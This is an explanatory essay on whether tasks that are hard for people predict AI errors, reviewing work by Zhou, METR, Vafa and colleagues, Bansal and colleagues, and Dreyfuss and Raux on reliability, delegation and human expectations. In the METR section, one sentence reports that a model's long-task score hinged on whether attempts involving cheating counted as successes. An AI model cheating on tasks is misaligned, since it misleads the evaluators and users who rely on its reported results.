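Zhou and colleagues found that models' errors are related to human difficulty, but that no level of difficulty is safe, because models make mistakes even on the easiest tasks. People often confuse this with the claim that errors are unrelated to human difficulty. Universitat Politècnica de València's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, sounds more like that claim, since it presents as a main concern that models' performance does not match people's perception of difficulty. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher commenting for Science Media Centre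 Spain, summarized the paper as finding that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions. The paper actually found that models' accuracy improved a lot on hard questions and little on easy ones.

Both claims can look plausible because a model's accuracy can correlate strongly with difficulty even when the model gets many easy questions wrong. Zhou and colleagues sorted the questions into 30 groups by difficulty and calculated a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the results. Suppose a model's accuracy fell by one percentage point from each group to the next, from 80% to 51%. The correlation would be perfect, but the model would still get a fifth of the questions in the easiest group wrong.

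The difference matters when people decide what to check. Suppose someone gives an AI system 200 easy tasks and 50 hard ones, checks only the hard ones, and corrects every error in them. The table compares three imagined models that each make 25 errors in total, so each is 90% accurate.

| Imagined model | Errors in 200 easy tasks | Errors in 50 hard tasks | Errors left after checking the hard tasks |
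|---|---|---|---|
| Errors unrelated to human difficulty | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Errors rarer on easy tasks | 4 | 21 | 4 |
| No errors on easy tasks | 0 | 25 | 0 |

For the model in the middle row, going by human difficulty is a good policy because it directs checking to where most of the errors are. But 98% accuracy on the easy tasks still leaves four errors in the unchecked work. A spot check of 20 easy tasks would miss all four about 65% of the time. For a 99% chance that all 200 are right, the model could fail on only about one easy task in 20,000. To be 95% confident that it was that reliable, someone would have to see it complete about 60,000 such tasks without a failure.

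People also make mistakes on easy tasks, and nobody expects a clerk to be perfect. Whether a model is safe to use at a given level of difficulty depends on how much harm an error could do. Four errors may not matter in a mailing list but could kill someone if they are in drug doses. The early LLaMA models answered less than 60% of the easiest questions correctly, which is unsafe by almost any standard. A model that is right 99.9% of the time may be safe for some jobs and not others, and a benchmark with a few hundred questions is too small to establish such a rate.

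### Newer models

In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave dozens of examples of the same problems in models released too late for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose the examples themselves, so the examples show that such failures still happened but not how often.

Studies of language find that human difficulty still helps predict model difficulty. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested people and models on sentences that readers often misunderstand, including garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation. Structures that were hard for people were also hard for models. On some other structures, including sentences with one clause nested inside another, the strongest models differed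 more from people because they did better.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compared models' success on Dutch word puzzles with three human answers to each puzzle. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 18% of the puzzles that all three people had missed, and its success rate rose steadily to 47% on those that all three had solved. Human difficulty was thus a useful predictor for this model, but it still failed more than half of the puzzles that were easiest for people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that everyone had missed, so someone who assumed that a puzzle too hard for three people was also too hard for this model would usually have been wrong. Manual inspection of these 43 puzzles found no single explanation.

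*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI systems that grade children's short answers, found that human difficulty did not explain which questions the systems graded badly. But it measured difficulty by how often human graders disagreed, and they may disagree because the grading rules are vague. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks with clear right answers.

### Tasks that take people longer

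The best evidence that human difficulty predicts AI success comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI agents, models that work through a task in many steps with the help of tools. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For each agent, it then fits the curve

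log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*),

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the agent's results. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time, which works out as 2^(*a*/*b*). It measures how hard a task the agent can do and not how long the agent works.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test how well the time a task takes people predicts whether AI succeeds at it. The relation was strong overall, but among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems than shorter ones. Advancing from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than advancing from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen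 and Fithian also note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success in understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues reported low predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Even within software, the time a task takes people predicts a system's average success rate much better than its success on any single task. METR reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts by the same system at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if human time alone determined the odds. A success is therefore good evidence that the system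 can repeat that task, but weaker evidence that it can do another task of the same length. If the system fails, asking it to try again will often produce another failure.

METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% success, because estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones. Its results support the claim that errors become more common as tasks get harder for people, but without that estimate they do not show whether agents can safely be left unchecked on tasks below some length.

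Estimates of long horizons have also become less certain for the strongest models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in mid-2026. In the January version of those tasks, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

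The trend in time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

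Horizons are also much shorter in companies' daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's results for the same models. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation adds some uncertainty, but the gap is large enough to make a benchmark horizon a poor guide to which real jobs someone can delegate.

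In 2025, Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem, and found that the models wrote longer chains of reasoning before answering the problems that took people more time. This is evidence that similar problems are demanding for both, but a model can reason briefly and still be wrong. The comparison may also become less informative as models do more without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put that model's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes of human time.

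### Why models fail at things people find easy

One cause is that language models receive text as numbers. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. A person reading the word "illicit" can see its letters, but if the tokenizer turns it into one or two numbers, those numbers don't show the double *l*. The model can then use the spelling only if it has learned it from other text.

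*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found large gaps between people and models on puzzles that ask for words that meet spelling constraints. More than 80% of human solvers found "loll" and "illicit", while models missed each of them 98% of the time. The study did not vary the tokenizer, so other factors, such as the words' rarity, may also have contributed. Models also agreed with one another about which puzzles were hard (an average correlation of 0.46) more than any of them agreed with people. This suggests that a second model is a poor check on the first, although the study measured the two kinds of agreement in somewhat different ways.

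Another cause is how often something appears in the training data. This partly explains why human difficulty helps predict model errors. People write more about Toronto than about a small town, so both people and models know more about it. Difficulty for people and difficulty for models differ when something is familiar to people but rare in text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) asked people and models to inflect invented words in four languages, for example by forming a plural. English was the hardest for people, while Catalan was the hardest for models. The number of people who use a language, which affects how much text there is to learn from, predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar. The result fits the explanation, though four languages are a small sample.

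Training on tasks that a computer can check produces a different kind of unevenness. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. A program can run code against tests or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, so developers can repeat this process millions of times without a person reading the results. They can't do that for choosing a research topic, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. It can therefore be easier to train a model to solve a problem that takes an expert days than to make a judgment that takes a sensible person a minute.

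METR's latest tests are consistent with this. Its November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), used much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

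The same mechanism may partly explain why METR could predict models' performance from how long tasks take humans. The tasks behind its time horizons had clear instructions and automatic scoring, and reinforcement learning works best under those conditions. Among tasks that suit this training, the longer ones are mostly harder. But when the comparison includes work that only a person can judge, a short task can be harder for a model than a long one. METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

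## Nineteen thousand guesses about what a model will get right next

When a model's errors only loosely match what people find difficult, the harm they do depends on which tasks people give it. A model that is bad at arithmetic does little damage if people only use it to write letters. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people make that choice. Participants guessed whether a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had done on a different question, and then guessed again. The study collected nearly 19,000 such judgments.

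### How a better model can do worse

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions and report the share it gets right. Vafa and colleagues argue that this share can mislead when people choose the questions. They propose to measure deployed performance, which is accuracy weighted by what people hand over:

Σ *h*(*x*) · *t*(*x*),

where *h*(*x*) is question *x*'s share of everything people give the model, and *t*(*x*) is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Vafa and colleagues assume that people hand over the questions they expect the model to get right. An experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) supports this, since belief in an AI system's accuracy was the strongest predictor of whether participants delegated to it. That belief depends on what people have seen the model do. The human generalization function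 is the rule by which a person who has seen a model answer one question changes their belief about its answer to another.

In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. The calculus model dominates the arithmetic model, meaning that it correctly answers every question the arithmetic model does.

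Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind, and a user first tries both models on one arithmetic question and one multivariable calculus question. The arithmetic model fails the calculus question, so the user gives it only arithmetic. The calculus model gets both right, and the user gives it all three kinds of question, because a person who can do multivariable calculus can also do single-variable calculus.

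| | Arithmetic model | Calculus model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the full test | 100 of 300 (33%) | 200 of 300 (67%) |
| Questions the user hands over | 100 | 300 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 100 |
| Deployed performance | 100% | 67% |

In use, the calculus model gives this user 100 more right answers than the arithmetic model and 100 more wrong ones. It is worse for the user only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. Deployed performance can't show which model is better for the user, because it is an average over the questions people hand over and doesn't reflect how many they hand over.

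Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible whenever one model dominates another, as long as the better model fails at least one question and the weaker one gets at least one right. If people gave the better model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it gets right, the better model would score 0% in deployment and the weaker one 100%. No real user would choose that badly. The proof rules out any guarantee that a better model will do better in use, but it doesn't establish how often a better model will do worse.

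A system's average quality can mislead users even if they don't choose their questions. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans compares a model to a bridge whose spans get weaker as they get longer. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who could tolerate spans of up to 6 metres should refuse to cross unless they can see which spans are short and use only those. In Gans's model, knowing where a system is reliable can make it worth using when its average quality would not.

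### Seven rounds of question pairs

Vafa and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions. They estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, learned how it had done on the other, and could then revise their estimate. The survey did not name a model. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks. Of these, 57 were subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that ranges from mathematics to law, and 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection designed to be hard for language models.

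In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs changed no belief. This is reasonable, since most pairs of exam questions have little to do with each other, but a random survey would mostly have recorded unchanged beliefs. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran the main survey in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change a belief. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the 10% that BERT ranked highest. The rest came from further down the ranking, so the search could still find cases that BERT had missed.

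The seven stages produced 18,480 judgments. For a final test, Vafa and colleagues had at least eight people judge each of 492 further pairs and counted the majority answer for each pair as one judgment, for a total of 18,972. Because they looked for pairs that change beliefs, the data are useful for studying what changes people's minds but not for estimating how often that happens in ordinary use.

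### What changed people's minds

Respondents changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. To estimate the difference on ordinary pairs of questions, Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict the probability of a change for 10,000 random pairs. The average was 0.46 when the model had answered the observed question wrong and 0.32 when it had answered correctly. Both figures are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT had learned from a sample with a high share of changes, but the respondents' own judgments differ in the same direction.

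This resembles the pitchfork effect in preschoolers, who held a woman's mistakes about dogs against her on other subjects. But it needn't be a bias. Suppose someone thinks a model has an 80% chance of answering one question correctly and a 70% chance of answering another correctly. If a right answer to the first would raise their estimate for the second to 72%, a wrong answer should lower it to 62%, because the two new estimates, weighted by the chances of a right and a wrong answer, have to average 70%. Someone who expects a model to be right most of the time should therefore react more strongly when it is wrong, and may not bother to report a rise of two percentage points.

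BERT's predictions also suggest that people take difficulty into account. A right answer to a basic question about colours would rarely change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer often would. In Rasch's model, this is the right way to reason about a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI in the same way because they assume that what is hard for people is hard for AI.

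Vafa and colleagues asked some respondents to explain their answers. One wrote that the model "had a problem with an easy question", as someone might say about a student. Another guessed that the model had a database of questions with known answers. So at least some people reason from a theory about how the machine works as well as from what they know about other people.

### Predicting a change of belief

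Vafa and colleagues measured how well a program can predict whether a pair of questions will change people's beliefs, using a statistic called AUC, for "area under the curve". If you pick at random one pair that changed people's beliefs and one that didn't, the AUC is the chance that the program scores the first pair higher, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

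The simplest program's only input was whether the observed answer was right, and it reached an AUC of 0.60. Adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, which received the text of both questions, reached 0.81. People's inferences are therefore similar enough for a small model to learn them from examples. However, the AUC measures how well BERT predicted changes in people's beliefs, not whether those beliefs were correct.

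The test pairs were also unusually clear-cut. Two-thirds came from the top 1% of BERT's ranking and one-third from the bottom 1%, so BERT would probably do worse on pairs from the middle. BERT was often wrong even about the top 1%. Only 43% of the test pairs changed the majority's belief, so even if all of those were from the top 1%, at most about 65% of the top pairs did.

GPT-4 reached only 0.64 on the same test. Vafa and colleagues suggest that larger models may lose some of the information needed to predict how people generalize. But they trained BERT on 18,480 judgments and gave GPT-4 ten examples in its prompt. Among the models they trained, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better than the 7-billion-parameter version (0.79 against 0.76), the opposite of what their suggestion implies.

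### Scoring eight models

Vafa and colleagues then asked how well people's beliefs would match the actual performance of eight language models. For each model, they sampled 500 pairs of questions, recorded which ones the model got right, and used BERT to estimate what a person would have believed after seeing one of the two answers. The score for each pair was

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

Here *y* is 1 if the model gets the new question right and 0 if it gets it wrong, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be right. A right answer adds *b* to the score and a wrong answer adds *α*(1 − *b*), so the score is higher when people expect the right answers and doubt the wrong ones. The weight *α* sets how much wrong answers count. Vafa and colleagues divided the total by the highest total possible for that model, so every score falls between 0 and 1.

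The weight *α* corresponds to how sure a person needs to be before using the model. If a right answer gains them one point and a wrong answer loses them *α* points, handing over a question gains them *b* − *α*(1 − *b*) points on average. This is positive when *b* is greater than *α*/(1 + *α*). If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains (*α* = 1), the threshold is 50%. If it loses 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%.

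The table shows the scores of four of the eight models at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama 2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at thresholds of 50% and 90%, but worst at 99%, where the small model Alpaca scored best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to overuse the models when errors have serious consequences. With a different scoring formula, they found a similar reversal, although GPT-4 was still the best at 95%.

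### Whether the reversal means that GPT-4 is worse to use

The gap between first and last place at 99% is only 0.013, and Vafa and colleagues give no margins of error for the scores. If GPT-4 got 150 of its 500 questions wrong, and beliefs about those questions had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, sampling error alone would typically shift its score by about 0.008. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the differences, because the order of all eight models at 99% is almost exactly the reverse of their order at 50%.

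A more serious problem is that the number of wrong answers hardly affects the score at high thresholds. When *α* is 99, nearly all of the score comes from wrong answers, but dividing by the highest possible total cancels out their number. The score is therefore close to one minus people's average belief in those answers. The scores imply that this belief was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca, and perhaps two percentage points higher for GPT-4.

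As a result, a model can get a lower score simply because people see it succeed more often. Suppose people who see a model answer a question correctly are 65% confident it will get the next one right, and people who see it answer incorrectly are 55% confident, whatever the questions are about. Suppose also that one model gets 50% of questions right and another gets 90% right, and that both make their errors at random.

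| | Less accurate model | More accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 50% | 90% |
| People's average belief in a wrong answer | 60% | 64% |
| Score at a 50% threshold | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Score at a 99% threshold | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Wrong answers accepted per 1,000 questions | 300 | 64 |

The last row assumes that people accept answers in proportion to their belief, accepting 60% of the answers they are 60% sure of. The more accurate model leads at 50% and trails at 99%, just as GPT-4 does, yet people accept about a fifth as many wrong answers from it. Both models' errors are random, so its errors aren't in surprising places either. GPT-4's low score may have other causes, but the score alone can't show that its errors are harder for people to predict or that it would do more harm.

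The calculation also doesn't describe a cautious user. Someone who needs to be 99% sure wouldn't hand over a question when they are about 60% sure, so they would make little use of either model. To find out how well GPT-4 does for such a user, researchers would need to look at the answers people were at least 99% sure would be right, and there would probably be few of them.

The beliefs in this calculation are also estimates. Where BERT predicted no change, Vafa and colleagues kept the belief a person would have had beforehand. Where it predicted a change, they adjusted the belief using averages of what respondents had reported after right and wrong answers. This is reasonable for a rough picture, but it could easily produce or hide a difference as small as 0.013.

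Real users also know more than the survey's respondents in some ways and less in others. They usually know which model they are using, and would probably expect more from GPT-4 than from Alpaca. They see many answers instead of one, so they could learn some of a model's peculiarities or become overconfident. Vafa and colleagues note that the effects of several answers could be combined with Bayes' rule, but they did not test whether people update that way. But outside a survey, nobody tells users whether an answer was right, and Zhou and colleagues found that people often accept wrong answers to hard questions. A user who does so may count a failure as a success and expect more of the model.

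Some individual judgments give more direct evidence. Vafa and colleagues give examples in which a respondent saw a right answer to one question and became more confident about another, which Llama 2 70B then got wrong. In one example, the model worked out an economic quantity correctly but failed a sum with small whole numbers. In another, it kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, then failed an almost identical puzzle. These examples don't depend on BERT or on the scoring formula, but Vafa and colleagues picked them as illustrations, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

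### Guesses about human answerers

If people misjudge AI because they reason about it as they would about a person, that reasoning should work better when a person gives the answers. Vafa and colleagues tested this in a small follow-up using high school chemistry and logic puzzles about ordering three objects. They collected 300 answers from 15 people and repeated the belief survey with 585 pairs of questions. They told respondents that some answers came from people and some from AI, but not which.

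Respondents predicted the human answerers better than the language models. Whether respondents expected a right or a wrong answer, a person was more likely than a model to give it. A difference in overall accuracy can't explain this, since a more accurate answerer would be right more often in both cases. Respondents also didn't know who had answered, so their attitude to machines can't explain it either. The difference must come from how each answerer's successes and failures are related.

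This is better evidence for a mismatch between human expectations and AI abilities than the ranking of the eight models, but it comes from 15 people and two tasks. All 18,972 judgments in the main survey were about language models, but MIT's news article about the research, *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), describes the finding as though the survey had also covered human answerers. In the article, Rambachan suggests that people may be worse at predicting language models because they have less experience with them, and may improve with practice.

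### A more accurate assistant that earned people less

An earlier experiment, reported in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), tested directly whether people can do worse with a more accurate system. Online workers sorted objects into defective and not defective with the help of a simulated assistant called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for declining. Accepting was therefore profitable on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Marvin's accuracy started at 80%, so always accepting would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed.

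Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, such as being wrong about every object that was both blue and square. Such a rule defines the system's error boundary, which separates the inputs it gets right from those it gets wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got an updated Marvin that was 85% accurate. Workers did better if the update only removed errors, so that Marvin failed only on small blue squares, for example. But if the update introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously got right, they did worse than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new boundary.

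Bansal and colleagues measured real choices with money at stake, and found a loss at a threshold of 80%, well below the 99% at which GPT-4 came last. But the updated Marvin failed on some objects that the old one had got right, so their result does not show a dominant model doing worse. The workers also relied on what they had learned about an older version, while Vafa and colleagues' respondents guessed about an unfamiliar model from one answer. The Marvin result applies most directly to people who keep using an AI product after its developer has replaced the model behind it.

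### Evidence from newer models

No one seems to have repeated Vafa and colleagues' survey with models from 2025 or 2026. The eight models they scored are long out of date, so their ranking has little bearing on which current model people would use best. Their findings about people may be less dated, since respondents were judging an unnamed model, but people now have several more years of experience with AI.

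Later studies have tested whether models still succeed and fail in combinations that would be strange in a person. For *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example of it, and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When asked whether something was an example, yes or no, they were wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

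Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A model that misunderstands in other ways can pass the exam without having learned the concept. They assume that a person who can define a concept can also use it, which is more plausible for recognizing a sonnet than for writing one. The study tested only models, so it doesn't show what people would have expected of the models.

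A model can do well on one task and poorly on a closely related one. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance varied widely between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, so success on one task was weak evidence of success on another. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers who use language models in place of human participants not to expect a model's abilities to generalize as a person's would.

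A repeat of the survey could avoid the problem with Vafa and colleagues' scoring formula by using the measure from *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025). This benchmark pairs a language model with a program that predicts its errors, and measures how many questions the pair has to reject to keep errors within a chosen limit. If a person replaced the program, a more accurate model would no longer score lower just for raising people's expectations, and people would have to reject more questions when they couldn't foresee a model's errors.

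## Mathematics problems and a parenting chatbot

Vafa and colleagues recorded how people's beliefs change from one question to another, whatever the reason. Dreyfuss and Raux tested one possible reason, human projection, in which people assume that the task features that predict human performance also predict AI performance. They studied the projection of difficulty in two laboratory experiments with school mathematics problems. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, they studied the projection of similarity, meaning how close a wrong answer seems to a useful one.

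### The ability model

Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people judge a solver with what they call the ability model, a more general version of Rasch's model. In both models, succeeding at a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than succeeding at an easy one, and failing at an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing at a hard one.

Suppose again that a stranger is equally likely to be strong (*a* = 2) or weak (*a* = −1), and that one task is easy (*d* = −1) and another is hard (*d* = 2). A strong stranger fails the easy task about 4.7% of the time, and a weak one fails it 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a stranger who fails the easy task has a 9% chance of being strong, which is 0.047 / (0.047 + 0.5). The table shows the same calculation for all four results.

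| Observed result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Belief that the stranger is strong | Expected success on another hard task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 50% | 27% |
| Fails the easy task | 5% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| Fails the hard task | 50% | 95% | 34% | 20% |
| Solves the easy task | 95% | 50% | 66% | 34% |
| Solves the hard task | 50% | 5% | 91% | 46% |

Dreyfuss and Raux's formula for failures is printed with its inequality sign reversed, which would make failing a hard task stronger evidence of low ability than failing an easy one. This is probably a slip, since their prediction requires the opposite, which Rasch's model also implies.

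Now suppose that the solver is an AI system whose chance of success doesn't depend on how hard people find a task. A good system solves 80% of tasks at every level of difficulty and a poor one solves 50%. A failure on any task, easy or hard, lowers the belief that the system is good from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%, and a success on any task raises it to 62%. Someone who judged the system as they would judge a person would overreact to failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones.

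People may also project only partly. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, the difficulty that someone perceives for an AI system is

*λ* · (difficulty for people) + (1 − *λ*) · (difficulty for AI),

where *λ* is between 0 and 1. They derive this from the idea that people start with human difficulty as a best guess and adjust it using a rough impression of what is hard for AI. The vaguer that impression is, the closer *λ* is to 1.

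### ChatGPT on school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice mathematics problems from TIMSS, an international study that tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science. The problems ranged from fourth grade to high school level. Many weren't available online, so ChatGPT could not have been trained on those. On average, about 40 adults tried each problem. Human difficulty averaged 30% and ranged from zero to more than 90%.

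The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, based on GPT-3.5, tried each problem once and solved 82%, compared with about 70% for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, so it did worse than people on the easiest tenth, which about 95% of people solved, and far better on the hardest tenth, which about 21% of people solved.

Zhou and colleagues found that models usually did make more errors on problems that people find harder, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that their result holds in general. Their appendix includes an exception in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, whose success rate fell by about 3 percentage points for every 10-point increase in human difficulty. GPT-4 solved about 98% of the easiest problems, and its success rate fell by only about 1 point for every 10. So how far human difficulty could mislead someone depended on which chatbot they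 used, even for the same problems.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

In the first experiment, each participant tried to solve ten problems and estimated the chance that another solver had got each one right. The other solver was a randomly chosen person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. Neither group knew about the other, so the instructions did not prompt anyone to compare ChatGPT with a human.

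On average, participants expected ChatGPT to solve 80% of the problems, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to solve about 90% of the problems that were easiest for people and 65% of the hardest, when it did about equally well on both. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for people, the success rate participants expected fell by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.7 points for a person. As a result, they could hardly tell which problems ChatGPT would solve. Where their estimate was 10 points higher, ChatGPT's success rate was only 0.6 points higher, compared with 5.8 points when they judged people. Bard's success rate fell with human difficulty about as steeply as participants expected ChatGPT's to.

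The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people project only part of human difficulty onto AI, or because they think ChatGPT is very good at mathematics. A strong solver's success falls slowly over a range of mostly easy problems. To find out which, Dreyfuss and Raux looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about human solvers. These participants' estimates for humans fell by 3.5 points for every 10, almost the same as for ChatGPT. High expectations may therefore explain much of the difference, though selecting optimists partly guarantees a gentle slope, because no estimate can exceed 100%.

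Participants then estimated the chance that the solver had got one very hard problem right, saw its answer to a different problem, and revised their estimate. In Dreyfuss and Raux's regressions, ChatGPT's success on a hard problem raised estimates by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. Failure on an easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. When the solver was a person, the corresponding differences were about 16 and 11 points.

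Difficulty thus affected how people reacted to ChatGPT's failures much less than how they reacted to its successes, and a later experiment with an AI assistant found no extra penalty for errors on easy tasks. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may consider how similar the problems are, as well as the AI's ability. People were predicting performance on a hard problem, so a success on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one.

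### Why projection leads to all or nothing

Wrong expectations might do little harm if people corrected them with experience. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore worked out what would happen to a manager who sees many results but never stops projecting. The manager can give the easy tasks and the hard tasks to either people or an AI system. In the experiment that followed, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each, so the best arrangement was to give people the easy problems and the AI system the hard ones.

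A manager who fully projects can't keep to this arrangement. If the AI system solves 66% of the hard problems while people solve 23%, Rasch's model implies that the system would solve about 96% of the easy ones, so the manager hands those over too. If the system had started with only the easy problems, where it solves 66% and people solve 78%, the model would imply that the system could solve only about 14% of the hard ones, and the manager would stop using it altogether.

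Once the AI system is given every problem, the manager sees it solve 66% of the easy ones and 66% of the hard ones. No level of ability in Rasch's model predicts equal success on easy and hard problems. The best fit predicts 90% on the easy problems and 42% on the hard ones, both higher than people's success rates. The manager therefore keeps using the system for every problem, although people would solve more of the easy ones than it does.

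Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this using Berk-Nash equilibrium, a state in which a person's choice is best given their belief, and their belief is the best available explanation of what they observe after making that choice. For a manager who fully projects, splitting the two kinds of task between people and AI is never an equilibrium. Using no AI is always an equilibrium, because the manager then sees nothing that could correct a low opinion of it. Using AI for everything is an equilibrium if the system is good enough overall, which in Rasch's model means that its success rates on the two kinds of task add up to more than people's.

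Suppose an AI system is equally good at both kinds of problem and gradually improves. A manager should give it the hard problems once it solves more than 23% of them, and the easy ones once it solves more than 78% of them. But a manager who projects won't use it until it solves more than about 51% of each kind, and may then use it for everything. Projection thus delays the use of AI at first and later leads to overuse, a pattern that Dreyfuss and Raux prove under more general assumptions.

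### Morgan and the black box

In the second experiment, participants acted as the manager for 60 training rounds, with 30 easy and 30 hard problems. In each round, they gave a problem to either a random person or the AI system and then learned whether that solver's answer was right. After training, they made one choice for ten more problems of each kind. The table shows how many problems each choice would solve on average.

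| Final choice | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for the hard problems only | 7.8 | 6.6 | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 6.6 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
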